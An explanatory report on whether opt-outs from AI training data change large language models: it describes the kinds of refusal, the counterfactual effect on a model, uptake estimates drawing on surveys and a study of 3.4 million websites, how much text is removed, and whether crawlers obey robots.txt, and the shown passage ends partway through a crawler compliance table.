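# Do individual opt-outs from training data change what large models learn?

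## What a training opt-out is and what would count as a change in the model

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from enormous amounts of text that people mostly wrote for other purposes. A training opt-out is a rule that lets a developer train on that text unless someone refuses. The refusal itself is also called an opt-out. Under an opt-in rule, the developer has to wait until someone agrees. Social platforms and chatbots now offer opt-outs in their settings, and websites publish them in files for crawlers, the programs that download web pages in bulk.

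People in the industry disagree about how much opt-outs matter. The Internet Architecture Board, a committee that oversees the Internet's long-term technical design, held a workshop on AI opt-outs in September 2024. *Report from the IAB Workshop on AI-CONTROL* (Nottingham and Krishnan, 2026) recounts that one AI vendor there seemed unworried because "there are plenty of tokens available" for training, even if many people opt out. (A token is the unit of text a model reads, about three quarters of an English word.) Other participants worried that the supply of data was shrinking. Assessing the effect of opt-outs on a particular model also requires knowing what it would have been like if it had been trained on the refused text, which depends on how developers build models.

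### How developers build a model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts until the model predicts the next token of a text well. Most developers publish little about the text they use, but ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released the whole training recipe for their open model, Apertus. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes four steps that most large models share in some form.

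The developers collected text, mostly from public datasets that other groups had assembled from web snapshots taken between 2013 and 2024. They dropped pages from sites that refused AI crawlers, replaced email addresses and bank account numbers with markers, and, in nine languages, removed the 5% of documents that a classifier rated most toxic. They then pretrained the model on 15 trillion tokens, with more mathematics and code towards the end. Pretraining is the first and largest training stage. The last stage, post-training, uses far less data (example conversations and comparisons between answers) to shape how the model behaves towards a user.

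An opt-out has to apply to the way a developer gets the text. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers disclose about pretraining, distinguishes between public datasets, the developer's own crawling, and usage data from the developer's products. Someone who wants to opt out both their blog and their chat logs therefore has to do so separately, on the website and in the chatbot's settings.

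Developers also discard a great deal of text that nobody has opted out. For twenty non-English languages with plenty of text online, Hernández-Cano and colleagues kept only the best-rated third of the documents, and later only the best-rated tenth. If the quality filter would have discarded someone's posts anyway, opting out doesn't change the model, and that person has no way to find out whether this is the case.

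The effect of a refusal also depends on its timing. Developers who respect site refusals at all usually check them only when they crawl. Hernández-Cano and colleagues instead applied the refusals in force in January 2025 to all the older snapshots, which removed an estimated 8% of English tokens and 4% of non-English tokens. In *Apertus 1.5*, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) applied newer refusals to their new data in the same retroactive way, but they resumed training from the finished Apertus 1.0 models. A site that first refused after January 2025 is therefore missing from the new data, but the starting weights still include whatever the older models had learned from it.

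### Four kinds of refusal

With an account opt-out, one user of a platform or chatbot refuses, through a setting or a form, to have what they write there used for training. The refusal has to reach the developer before the text goes into a training set. Its importance depends on the default, and King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, found that six large US developers all appear to train on chats unless the user objects.

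A site signal is a machine-readable refusal that a website publishes, usually in its robots.txt file, a plain text file that lists the parts of a site crawlers should leave alone. In October 2026 four large developers backed a single shared signal for AI training in that file (Rijo 2026, *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*). The site's administrator controls the file, so people who write on a forum or a social network depend on the administrator, who may not let them express their own preferences fully, or at all (Nottingham and Krishnan). When the platform or host sets the signal on its users' behalf, the result is delegated consent. If somebody copies a post to another site, the second site's rules apply. A preference embedded as metadata in the content's own file would travel with the copy, but software often strips metadata, and purely textual content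 has nowhere to put it.

A registry entry attaches the refusal to a work, wherever copies of it appear. The best-known example is for images. *One Size Does Not Fit All*, by the company Spawning, describes its search tool for LAION-5B, a public collection of training images, where creators can find their own pictures and add them to a Do Not Train Registry. According to Open Future's *spawning ai announces to have collected opt out requests*, the registry received opt-outs for 80 million artworks, and the image-model developer Stability AI promised to respect them in its next training run. Registries typically recognise a work by a fingerprint computed from its content. Workshop participants thought this suited closed fields such as commercial music better than the whole Internet. An EU registry was still only a proposal when Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026) listed it in October.

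An erasure request comes after training, when the text has already shaped the model's parameters, so deleting the stored copy doesn't change the model. The developer also can't exclude the text's influence when the model answers, because every answer uses all the parameters and nobody can identify which training data led to it. The developer can train again without the text, try unlearning (changing the trained model so that it behaves as if it had never used the data), or promise to leave the text out of future training. *EngGPT2*, the 2026 technical report on a model from the company Engineering, describes opt-outs of this last kind. Regulators can demand more. King and colleagues report that the US Federal Trade Commission made three companies delete algorithms along with the personal data used to build them, though by 2025 it had taken no such action against a large language model developer.

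### The counterfactual effect

Suppose a developer trains two models in exactly the same way, except that the full model's corpus includes one woman's posts and the reduced model's doesn't. Over the years she has written 20,000 tokens about keeping a discontinued loom in repair, which is about one token in 750 million in a corpus the size of Apertus's. When each model is asked 100 times which screw fits the loom's brake, the full model is right 60 times and the reduced model 5 times. On a general knowledge test, the full model scores 71.2 and the reduced model 71.3. (The numbers are invented.) Leaving out her posts greatly changed the answers to one question without visibly changing the test score.

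The counterfactual effect is the difference between the model trained with certain data and the model trained without it. Written out, for a corpus D, the woman's posts P, a training procedure T and any measurement M:

effect of P on M = E[ M(T(D)) ] − E[ M(T(D without P)) ]

E is the average over repeated training runs, which differ by chance even on identical data. Researchers have mostly studied a special case called counterfactual memorization. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) defines this for a single document as how well models perform on the document when it was in their training set, minus how well they perform on it when it was not. In the general form, M can be anything an assessor cares about, including things that have little to do with the wording of the posts.

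Usually only one of the two models exists. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) makes this explicit using the notation of potential outcomes from econometrics. Researchers can observe how a model performs on a document it trained on, but they have to estimate how it would have performed had it never seen that document. No developer will repeat a run of 15 trillion tokens to measure the effect of one person's opt-out. The 2021 work avoided this problem by training a set of models on random subsets of the data, then grouping them, for each document, by whether they had seen it.

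A single pair of models also gives a noisy estimate, as *TRAP* (2026) notes, because the result depends on randomness in the data split and in training. In the loom example, the gap of 0.1 on the general test could easily be noise, and the assessor would need several runs of each model to tell.

The effect also depends on what other people wrote. If another enthusiast has quoted the woman's instructions on a different site, the reduced model may learn the screw size from there, and the effect of her posts shrinks towards zero even though she worked it out. The comparison measures what her text adds to the rest of the corpus, so her opt-out changes the model less when others have copied her.

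Larger removals also require a choice about what replaces the missing text. *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 study of filtering as a safeguard, removed about 8% of pretraining documents and trained the filtered models on the remaining text slightly more than once, so that every model trained on 550 billion tokens. This separates the effect of removing particular content from the effect of training on less text. A developer who trained on fewer tokens would combine the two effects, though the difference hardly matters when only 20,000 tokens are removed.

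### Whose data, and which change

The smallest unit an assessor might remove is one person's data, which is what most people have in mind when they opt out. The next is the data of everyone who refuses under the present rules. This group's effect is not the sum of its members' effects, so refusing can make a difference for the group even when it makes almost none for any one member. If ten people each explain the same obscure repair, removing one explanation has almost no effect because nine remain, but the model loses the knowledge if all ten are removed.

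The third unit is everyone who would refuse under another default. Xu and colleagues illustrate how much the default can matter for websites. For one large collection of web pages with images, they considered a strict rule that kept a page only if its domain appeared in an existing database of robots.txt files, which would have discarded roughly 96% of the collection. The rule they adopted excludes only the domains on their refusal list and removes roughly 2%. Most of the difference comes from sites with no recorded answer, and neither figure measures how many of those sites would refuse if asked.

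The evidence is rarely about individual people. Apertus's filters apply to whole domains, and studies of counterfactual memorization usually examine single documents. One person's text is typically spread across several sites and many documents, so applying either kind of result to individuals requires some guesswork.

An opt-out could change a model's capabilities, values or privacy leakage, and each should be tested separately. Capabilities are what the model can do, such as answering questions or writing code. Values are the judgments and attitudes that show in its answers, including what it declines to help with. Privacy leakage is the release of personal or verbatim training text. These can change independently. Hernández-Cano and colleagues trained Apertus with a method that leaves a random selection of tokens out of the prediction target, which strongly suppressed word-for-word recall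 while performance on ordinary tasks held up. When Xu and colleagues repeated a small set of instruction examples five times during late pretraining, benchmark scores rose but safety behaviour got worse, because the model overfitted to the few examples of declining a request.

### Why a flat average is weak evidence

Assessors usually compare average benchmark scores. An unchanged average rules out a broad loss of ability, but the model may still have lost particular facts. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions, losing one tested fact lowers the score by a tenth of a percentage point, and a lucky gain on another question cancels that out. The loom question isn't on the benchmark at all. A model can therefore lose a fact that came from a single source without any change in its published scores.

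Apertus 1.5 provides two real cases of an average hiding a change, though neither involves opt-outs. During the first stage of its training on text, images and audio together, the combined loss (the average prediction error over all three) stayed stable while the loss on text alone rose slowly. Earlier, Xu and colleagues had discarded a first run of the smaller model because the scripts had silently left out the high-quality English web text, the mathematics and the code. The text loss eventually recovered in that run, so the loss alone made the model look fine, but the scores on text evaluations did not recover. The learning rate had also been set too high, so the missing text can't fully explain those scores.

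A better test includes some questions based on the removed text, with their results reported separately from the general score. With enough of these narrow questions, a few answers will change by chance, so this comparison also needs repeated training runs.

### The assessor's steps

The work goes in a particular order, because the size of the removal decides which tests are worth running.

1. Estimate uptake, the share of people or sites that refuse when they could.
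2. Work out how much text disappears as a result, in tokens, after allowing for copies and for text the filters would have dropped anyway.
3. Train models with and without that text and compare their capabilities.
4. Measure what one person's data contributes.
5. Check whether refusing lowers the chance that a model leaks the refuser's information.
6. Check whether the people who refuse differ enough from those who stay to shift the model's values.
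7. Compare designs, and choose one under which refusals reach the model.
8. Judge what opt-outs achieve in law and legitimacy where the model stays much the same.
9. Weigh the results together, keeping findings about websites apart from findings about people.

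## Estimating how many people will opt out

Uptake depends mainly on what happens to people who do nothing, how many know they have a choice, and how much work a refusal takes. An assessor can put these into a small formula. Under an opt-out rule,

share refusing = A × W × C

A is the share of users who know they can refuse, W is the share of those who would rather refuse, and C is the share of those who then find the setting or form and complete it. Under an opt-in rule, doing nothing keeps the data out of training, so

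share staying out = 1 − A × Y × C

where Y is the share of informed users who would agree. Under a forced choice, the service asks everyone and doesn't continue until they pick yes or no. A and C are then close to 1, so the share refusing is close to W, although the wording and layout of the question can shift the answers.

Suppose a service has 1,000 users, and half of them know about its training rule. Half of all users would rather refuse, a fifth would happily agree, and the rest don't mind. Of the people who know about the rule and want to change their setting, one in ten does so. These numbers are invented, and the example assumes that people who know about the rule hold the same views as everyone else. With these same opinions, an opt-out rule produces 25 refusals, or 2.5% of users. Requiring everyone to choose produces at least 500 refusals. An opt-in rule produces 10 agreements,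 so 99% of users stay out.

### What happens to people who do nothing

People who use chatbots privately are nearly always under an opt-out rule. King and colleagues read 28 policies and help pages from six US developers, most of them as they stood in May 2025, to find each developer's default and whether users could opt out. They found an opt-out at OpenAI and Microsoft but no clear one at Meta. They are inconsistent about Google, reporting an opt-out in one place and no clear way to opt out in another. Amazon's written policies don't mention AI training, although a notice inside its Nova chatbot does. By September 2026, *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* (James, 2026) gave opt-out instructions for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI and xAI's Grok.

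Some users of the same products are left out of training by default. The developers generally don't train on business customers' data, and OpenAI does so only if the organisation opts in. Google trains on chats from users aged 13 to 18 only if they agree, and Microsoft doesn't train on chats from signed-in users under 18. An opt-out rate for "ChatGPT users" or "Gemini users" is therefore ambiguous unless it's clear which users it covers.

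Anthropic changed its default in 2025. Until then it trained on chats with Claude only if the user had switched training on. In August, Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, reported that from late September the company would train on chats unless the user switched it off. Existing users had to decide by 28 September, according to Çıtak (2025), in *Claude users must opt out of data training before Sept 28 deadline*. The question came in a pop-up window with the training switch already on. As ICAI's *Anthropic’s Claude to Begin AI Training on User Chats by Default* explains, users who wanted to refuse had to turn the switch off before they clicked Accept. (ICAI is the Institute of Chartered Accountants of India.)

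Every existing user had to respond, so this was close to a forced choice, but agreeing was the quickest response. A refusal applied only to later chats. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks terms of service, quotes a clause under which Anthropic still trains on a refuser's chats if the user has given feedback on them or they are flagged for safety review. The share of users who refuse is therefore an upper limit on the share whose chats stay out of training completely.

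Social platforms vary more in the opt-outs they offer. InternetUA's *Ваші фото вже у базах даних* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of advice from the website Lifehacker, describes their policies as of September 2026. LinkedIn trains on posts, comments, profiles and CVs by default but lets users turn this off, and X has a similar setting. TikTok users have to fill in an objection form. YouTube lets creators refuse training by other companies but not by Google. Reddit licenses its users' posts to OpenAI and Google with no way to opt out, so uptake there is zero regardless of what users want.

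### What a default did on 3.4 million websites

The best measurement of how much a default matters for AI opt-outs covers websites. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, started with every Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German domain recorded in recent months by Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of web pages and the main source of web text for training. In October 2026 a crawler visited all of them and received responses from 3,445,751 sites.

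A site counted as refusing if its robots.txt file blocked a named AI crawler from the whole site, if it carried a machine-readable line against AI training, or if one of a few standard files contained a plain-language statement against it. Rules that block every crawler didn't count, because they don't mention AI. By this measure 45,837 sites refused, about 1.3%. The rate ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. Counting the blanket blocks would raise the range to 1.19%–4.03%.

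Lawenda then worked out who had written each refusal. Most site owners don't write their own robots.txt. The vendor that supplies their shop software, hosting or network often generates the file for thousands of customers, so its files share a recognisable template. Some vendors include a refusal unless the owner turns it off, and others include one only if the owner asks.

| Vendor | What happens if the owner does nothing | Share of the vendor's sites that refuse |
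|---|---|---|
| IdoSell (Polish online shops) | The site refuses | 95.2% |
| Shoptet (online shops) | The site refuses training but allows search | 60.3% in the Czech Republic, 62.4% in Slovakia, 67.0% in Hungary |
| Cloudflare's managed robots.txt | The site doesn't refuse | 0.32% to 2.09%, depending on the country |
| Squarespace (website builder) | The site doesn't refuse | 0.19% |

When a vendor turns the opt-out on by default, it is on at 60% to 95% of the vendor's sites, compared with at most 2.1% when site owners have to turn it on themselves. The lowest rate in the first group is nearly 30 times the highest in the second.

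Lawenda's data are observational. People who open a Polish online shop may differ from people who build a Squarespace site, and Lawenda drew up the hypotheses after a first look at the data. But the history of Shoptet's setting comes close to a natural experiment. Lawenda checked archived copies of 25 Shoptet shops and found that on 23 of them the refusal line appeared between a capture in August 2026 and one in September, which fits a single software release. A trial shop that Lawenda opened in November came with the refusal preselected. Thousands of shops apparently began refusing AI training within a few weeks without their owners choosing to.

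Shoptet's setting largely accounts for the national figures. If its sites had published no refusal, the Czech rate would have been 0.84% instead of 3.82%, and the Slovak rate 0.88% instead of 2.94%. In a statistical model, controlling for each site's platform reduced the gap between the Czech Republic and Germany from 3.24 percentage points to 0.33. Many more Czech than German site owners rent their shops from a company that refuses for them, so the higher Czech rate doesn't show that they care more about AI training.

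Lawenda calls this delegated consent, and it accounts for 78% of refusals on the Czech list, 71% on the Slovak list and 15% to 20% on the other three. Sites whose platform writes no signal stay open to AI crawlers, also without a decision by their owners. The data don't show whether the shopkeepers know about the setting or agree with it, and it is still unsettled whether a vendor's default legally counts as the owner's refusal. A few companies can change a national refusal rate severalfold in a month, so an assessor should ask about their plans before extrapolating any trend.

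The rate of deliberate refusal is much lower than the headline figures. Lawenda classified about half of the refusals in Poland, Hungary and Germany as individual files, written for one site, but checks suggested that software had generated 43% of those files. After merging files that differed only in trivial ways, such as the site's name, Lawenda put individually written refusals at 0.23% to 0.44% of reachable sites. This range excludes owners who switched on a vendor's option.

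Sites on the Tranco list, a research ranking of the most visited websites, refused 3.6 to 13 times as often as unranked sites in the same country. Of the 131 German sites in the top 10,000, 31.3% refused. Earlier work that Lawenda cites found the same pattern. Longpre and colleagues (2024) audited three training corpora and found restrictive rules on 26.5% of the 2,000 domains with the most text, compared with 3.4% of a random sample. Fletcher (2024) found that 48% of the top news sites in ten countries blocked OpenAI's crawlers by the end of 2023.

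Large sites have staff who know about robots.txt, and they have content worth protecting or selling. Lawenda didn't measure resources or motives, so the gap between large and small sites doesn't show how many small owners would refuse if refusing were easier. Some owners may want to stay visible in AI search. Because of the gap, surveys of top sites badly overstate uptake on the ordinary web. The small share of sites that refuse can also hold a larger share of the text, which is probably partly why the Apertus developers lost an estimated 8% of their English tokens to site refusals.

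Two gaps in the method make the measured rates too low. The first is that Common Crawl obeys robots.txt, so a site that blocks its crawler rarely appears on any list derived from it. To measure this effect, Lawenda drew 10,000 domains at random from the official register of all Slovak domains. Among the reachable sites, 4.30% refused, against 2.94% on the Common Crawl list, so the list had missed about a third of Slovak refusals. Anyone who counts refusals only among the domains in a training corpus will likewise miss many of the sites that refuse most thoroughly. The second gap is that some owners block AI crawlers in their provider's network, which leaves no trace in the files Lawenda collected.

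The classification looks sound. A language model labelled 300 sites without access to the classifier's labels, and the two agreed on 299. A separate search for refusals the classifier had missed found one in 100 suspicious cases, which implies that the classifier caught at least 76% of all refusals.

This evidence is about site owners, and the exact percentages don't carry over to individuals, because a shopkeeper choosing a setting for a business isn't in the same position as someone with ten years of family photos on Facebook. But it seems likely that few individuals will change a default setting either, even when the change takes one click.

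### What people want when a survey asks them

The closest thing to a measurement of what users want is a survey from Germany. In 2025 Meta began training on the public posts of adult Facebook and Instagram users in the EU (*Making AI Work Harder for Europeans*, 2025). The privacy group noyb (2025) then commissioned the Gallup Institute to survey 1,000 Meta users in Germany. Only 7% wanted Meta to use their personal data for AI training (10% of men and 4% of women). The other 93% may include people who don't mind either way as well as outright opponents, and noyb's release doesn't separate the two groups. The survey therefore shows only that W, the share of users who wish to refuse, is at most 93%.

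noyb had an interest in the result. It had already sent Meta a cease-and-desist letter and was considering a class action. Meta relies on a "legitimate interest" in the data instead of asking for consent, and that argument depends partly on what users could reasonably expect, so a survey showing that users were surprised and unhappy would help noyb's case. The release also scales the German answers up to all 274 million Meta users in the EU, although a German sample can't show what people in Spain or Poland think. Still, 7% is low enough that a more neutral sponsor would probably have found few supporters too.

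The survey also helps estimate A, awareness. noyb reports that 73% of the users had heard of Meta's plans, although the same release elsewhere puts it at almost two thirds. Far fewer remembered Meta's own messages, with 40% of Instagram users recalling the notification in the app and 39% of Facebook users recalling the email. Recall was much lower among people aged 16 to 30 (21%) than among those over 60 (48%).

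In mid-2024, before a planned start date that it later postponed, Meta said it had sent European users 2 billion notifications and emails linking to the opt-out form, or several per user, according to ABC News' *Facebook owner Meta seeks to train AI model on European data*. The Irish data protection regulator, the DPC, confirms that Meta notified all users in both 2024 and 2025. Yet after both rounds, most people in the German survey couldn't remember receiving a message. Forecasts that set A equal to the share of users the company contacted will therefore be far too high.

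At most 73% of German users both knew about the plans and would rather have refused, because only 73% had heard of them. Since 7% supported the plans, at least 66% had heard of them without being in favour. Some of these people won't have minded much, so the share with a reason to object is smaller, by an unknown amount.

Nobody asked the respondents whether they had actually objected. Answering a survey question takes almost no effort, and privacy surveys tend to find far more concern than action. Forecasting opt-outs from these opinions requires C, which is missing.

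### How much work a refusal takes

Meta's European objection process is a fairly easy account opt-out, so it is a useful benchmark. Hamburg's data protection authority says users need separate forms for Facebook and Instagram but don't have to give reasons. The DPC says Meta made the form easier to use at its request, made it work inside the apps and kept it available for over a year. *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object* (Cole, October 2026) describes users going through Instagram's privacy centre to a form that asked why they objected, then later receiving an email approving the objection.

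In May 2025 the consumer group Verbraucherzentrale NRW asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop Meta's training, and the court refused after a summary review. The judges thought the average user could object without difficulty and that the roughly six weeks between Meta's announcement and the start of training were long enough. They accepted that users could hardly assess the technical side of the decision, but noted that anyone in doubt could object. Users could also keep their posts out by making them private.

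The judges also noted that some people and organisations can't object. Someone who appears in another person's public post depends on that person to object, even if they have never had a Meta account. Schools, nurseries, businesses and fan pages have no objection form, so whatever they keep public goes into the training data. For these people, the result is zero however high A and W are, unless an account holder acts for them. An uptake figure based on account holders leaves them out.

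Outside Europe, the form is often missing. Cole, whose accounts are American, didn't see the option from a US location. The option appeared when Cole routed the connection through London, but clicking it led to an error page saying the form was available only in certain regions. InternetUA adds that people elsewhere can only file a complaint if Meta's AI reveals their personal data in an answer.

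Meta promised in April 2025 to honour every objection form (Fortune, 2025), so it presumably knows how many it has received. Searches found no published count from Meta, or from Anthropic for its 2025 pop-up, and a briefer search found none from OpenAI or LinkedIn. According to the Cologne judgment, the Irish regulator told Meta to report in October 2025 on how well its safeguards were working, and that report may well include the number.

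### Whether a forced choice would close the gap

If many people want to refuse but few do, asking everyone directly should narrow that gap. Lawenda describes three approaches a platform can take: refuse by default and tell owners how to change that, ask each owner at sign-up, or leave the matter alone. Refusing by default produces the most refusals, and asking gives the clearest evidence of what owners want. Leaving the matter alone respects owners' freedom, but the low use of optional settings shows that most owners then do nothing.

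Since July 2025, Cloudflare has asked new customers whether they want to block AI crawlers. Their answers would be the best available measurement of W for websites, because the owners have to choose and the choice takes effect. Lawenda's study doesn't include these answers, and nobody can reconstruct them by crawling websites because Cloudflare enforces the block in its own network.

Experience with cookie banners suggests that even a forced choice wouldn't measure opinion accurately. Lawenda cites a field study by Utz and colleagues (2019), who found that preselected options, nudges and the position of the notice all change how people respond. Anthropic's pop-up had a preselected option. Users who just want to return to a conversation will tend to press the most prominent button, so a prompt with agreement preselected may produce a result much closer to the opt-out figure than to what users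 want.

### Low, middle and high estimates

The table gives the share of people whose data would stay out of training under each rule. It covers adults who have an account and a working way to refuse, and applies the German survey's results to all of them. The estimates use a guess that half of these adults would rather refuse, because the survey only shows that the share is at most 93%. The last column gives the nearest measurement for websites as a check.

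| Rule | Low | Middle | High | Nearest measurement on websites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-out | 1% | 4% | 18% | 0.19% to 2.09% of a vendor's sites switched a refusal on |
| Forced choice | 25% | 50% | 93% | None published |
| Opt-in | 50% | 95% | over 99% | 95% of IdoSell shops refused, and about 99% of Shoptet shops hadn't agreed to training |

The opt-out estimates start from the 37% of users who have heard about the rule and would rather refuse (0.73 × 0.5, if the two are unrelated). In the low estimate, one in fifty of them completes the form; in the middle estimate, one in ten; and in the high estimate, one in two. These three fractions are also guesses. The website settings suggest that the true fraction is nearer the low end, but Meta's users got repeated messages and heavy news coverage, while the typical owner of a Squarespace site did not. The low estimate is better for a switch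 in a chatbot's settings that nobody has drawn attention to. The high estimate would require users to be about as motivated as the operators of large German sites, 31.3% of which refused.

For a forced choice, the middle estimate assumes that the half of people who would rather refuse do so and everyone else agrees. The high estimate assumes that everyone refuses except the 7% who are in favour. The low estimate assumes that half of the people who would rather refuse click through and agree. Anthropic's pop-up probably falls between the middle estimate for opt-out (4%) and the low estimate for forced choice (25%), a range so wide that people outside the company can infer little about it.

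For opt-in, the middle estimate assumes that all the supporters who have heard about the rule sign up, which is 0.73 × 0.07, or about 5% of users. The high estimate of how many people stay out assumes that only one in ten of those supporters signs up. The low estimate assumes that everybody hears about the rule and everyone who isn't opposed signs up.

The opt-in figures for websites come from counting the owners who moved away from a vendor's default refusal. About 1% of Shoptet shops carried a line permitting all uses, and roughly a third or more carried no line. Lawenda couldn't establish why. The shops with no line would be included in training under an opt-out rule but excluded under an opt-in rule.

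The opt-out range lies below the other two, which overlap between 50% and 93%. Someone who knows only that an opt-out rule applies can therefore expect most people's data to go into training. Better evidence about opinions could at most roughly double the opt-out estimates, because W can't exceed 93%, but C could change them by a factor of 25. If Meta or Anthropic published the share of notified users who objected, that would improve the opt-out estimate more than any further survey.

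## Working out how much text is removed

Uptake counts people or sites, but a model trains on tokens. If 4% of a platform's users refuse, the corpus shrinks by much less than 4%, because the platform supplies only part of it and some of the refused text gets in by another route. Four numbers are enough for a first estimate:

r = s × u × c × (1 − k)

The source makes up a share s of the corpus, and people who opted out wrote a share u of the source's text. The developer applies a share c of their opt-outs before training, and a share k of the opted-out text survives as copies elsewhere. The share of the corpus that disappears is r.

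Suppose a developer has a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, and 2% of it, or 200 billion tokens, comes from one social platform. Users who opt out wrote 3% of the platform's text, which is 6 billion tokens. The developer applies every opt-out in time, so c is 1. A quarter of the opted-out text also appears on other sites the developer still uses, so 1.5 billion tokens stay in the corpus and 4.5 billion are removed. The corpus loses 0.045% of its text, or about one token in 2,200.

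Now suppose the platform switches to an opt-in rule and 7% of users agree, the share that wanted Meta to use their data in noyb's German survey. If these users write as much as everyone else, u rises to 93% and the corpus loses about 1.4%, or 140 billion tokens, which is 31 times the loss under the old default. The other inputs are invented, and no platform has published the real figures.

### Changing one number at a time

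Each row of this table changes one number in the opt-out case and leaves the rest alone.

| Change | Share of the corpus lost | Tokens lost |
|---|---|---|
| None (s = 2%, u = 3%, c = 1, k = 25%) | 0.045% | 4.5 billion |
| The platform supplies 0.2% of the corpus | 0.0045% | 450 million |
| The platform supplies 10% of the corpus | 0.225% | 22.5 billion |
| Refusers wrote 1% of the text | 0.015% | 1.5 billion |
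| Refusers wrote 18% of the text | 0.27% | 27 billion |
| The developer applies a tenth of the refusals | 0.0045% | 450 million |
| No copies survive | 0.06% | 6 billion |
| Copies of 90% of the refused text survive | 0.006% | 600 million |

The values of 1% and 18% for u are the low and high opt-out estimates from the previous section. Using them assumes that people who opt out write as much as other users, which may not be true. If the 3% who opt out post three times as much as the average user, u is 9% and the loss triples. If they opened accounts but never posted, the loss is close to zero.

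The assessor should measure s and u on text that has passed the developer's quality filters, since the filters would have dropped other posts even if nobody had refused. The developer can also refill the corpus with documents that the filters ranked just below the cutoff, so r measures how much text was refused rather than how much the corpus shrinks.

Chats with a chatbot need a separate calculation if the developer uses them in post-training, which uses far less text than pretraining. Suppose a developer post-trains on 5 billion tokens, takes 40% of them from users' chats, and loses 4% of those chats to opt-outs. That removes 80 million tokens, or 1.6% of the post-training text, which is a larger share than the opt-in rule removed from the pretraining corpus.

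### How much text the refusing websites hold

For websites, researchers can skip part of the formula and count the refused tokens directly, because a public corpus records which domain each document came from. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) was the first study to do this. It examined 14,000 domains behind three public training corpora and tracked how their rules changed over time. In the year from 2023 to 2024, robots.txt restrictions came to cover at least 5% of all tokens in C4, a corpus that Google built from a 2019 snapshot of the web. Among C4's most actively maintained and important sources, the share was at least 28%. Terms of service that restrict crawling covered 45% of C4, but those are legal pages for human readers, and crawlers don't check them.

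The closest newer figure is the estimated 8% of English tokens that the Apertus developers lost because websites refused, although they used a different corpus and defined refusal differently. This loss is well over a hundred times the loss in the hypothetical platform example. An assessor who has only heard that "opt-outs removed 8% of the data" should ask whether websites or individuals refused.

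Other recent studies count sites without measuring how much text each one holds. For *The Odyssey of robots.txt Governance*, Cui, Zha and colleagues collected 582,281 robots.txt files from the million most visited domains in April 2024. About 7.4% of the files named at least one of 18 crawlers linked to language models, and 2.3% named GPTBot, which collects training text for OpenAI. The 7.4% figure overstates refusal, because a file can name a crawler without blocking it and the 18 include ordinary search crawlers such as Microsoft's Bingbot.

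The same study used archived files to follow a smaller group of 441 very popular sites. At the start of 2023, 149 of them named one of these crawlers, and by April 2025, 292 did. The number rose by about 60% in the year to March 2024 and by about 17% in the 13 months after that.

Some sites object to training without saying so in a form that crawlers read. Cui and colleagues found 98 sites whose terms or policies forbid AI training. Only 43 of them fully blocked GPTBot, and 18 let all 13 training-related crawlers in the study read everything. A few sites make mistakes in their robots.txt file. The correct line for blocking a whole site is "Disallow: /", but 74 sites had written "Disallow: *", which common software treats as permission. One of them was weather.com, which made this mistake with GPTBot.

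### Refusals that arrive after the text

A refusal can only remove text that the developer hasn't yet trained on. Suppose the platform's users have posted at a steady rate for ten years, and the developer copied the first nine years of posts before anyone could refuse. If the developer keeps using that copy and applies refusals only to new posts, c is about 0.1, and the loss in the worked case falls from 4.5 billion tokens to 450 million.

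The developer could raise c again by deleting refusers' posts from the stored copy before the next training run, as the Apertus developers did with old web snapshots. Hamburg's data protection authority, in its advice on objecting to Meta's training, states that training can't be reversed. Unless the developer retrains the model or tries unlearning, an objection made after a training run only affects later models.

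Websites had the same problem. No site could refuse GPTBot by name until OpenAI announced it in August 2023. Cui and colleagues found that the popular sites that added GPTBot to their robots.txt files took a median of 27 days to do so. The median was 38 days for Google-Extended, the name that controls Google's use of pages for its Gemini models, and 209 days for an early Anthropic crawler that the company hadn't documented. Even sites that refused within a month already had many years of pages archived.

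Late refusals could also explain why some models seem to have been trained on text from sites that refuse crawlers. Cui and colleagues took sentences from articles on sites that refuse the main developers' crawlers and asked language models to produce the next sentence. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro came close to the original wording for 112 of 1,796 sentences, the most of any model tested. Cui and colleagues read this as a sign that models had been trained on text against the publishers' wishes, but accepted that the text could have come through other channels.

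All 1,796 sentences date from before 10 May 2023. The names sites now use to refuse training by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all appeared later, so those companies could have collected the sentences before any site could use those names. Early collection is a weaker explanation for Meta, whose crawler dates from 2010. The method is also weak for commercial models. The prompt listed words that the answer had to contain, so a model could sometimes assemble the right sentence without having memorized it.

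### Whether crawlers obey

The next loss comes from crawlers that ignore a refusal published in time. The best-designed test is *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (Kim, Bock and colleagues, 2025). They analysed about 3.9 million requests to 36 websites run by their university, mostly from February and March 2025, and experimented on one busy site. The baseline was the site's usual robots.txt file, which allowed nearly everything. The university then replaced it with three stricter files in turn, each for two weeks. The first asked crawlers to wait 30 seconds between pages, the second let most crawlers read only one folder, and the third closed the whole site to them.

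Each crawler's score is the share of its requests that the rule allowed. Even when the whole site is closed, a crawler may fetch robots.txt, so one that reads the file and leaves scores 100%. The average score, weighted by traffic, was 62% for the waiting rule, 31% for the folder rule and 26% for the closed site.

Those averages say little about AI training, because they include link-preview tools, browsers running under automatic control and general scraping software. The group that Kim and colleagues label AI data scrapers, which includes the main training crawlers, scored 77% when the site was closed. Individual crawlers differed much more:

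| Crawler | Operator | Type | One folder open | Whole site closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | OpenAI | Data scraper | 31% | 100% |
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic | Data scraper | 100% | 100% |
| Bytespider | ByteDance | Data scraper | 0% | 3% |
| Amazonbot | Amazon | AI search | 100% | 100% |
| Applebot | Apple | AI search | 44% | 4% |
| PerplexityBot | Perplexity | AI search | 90% | 20% |

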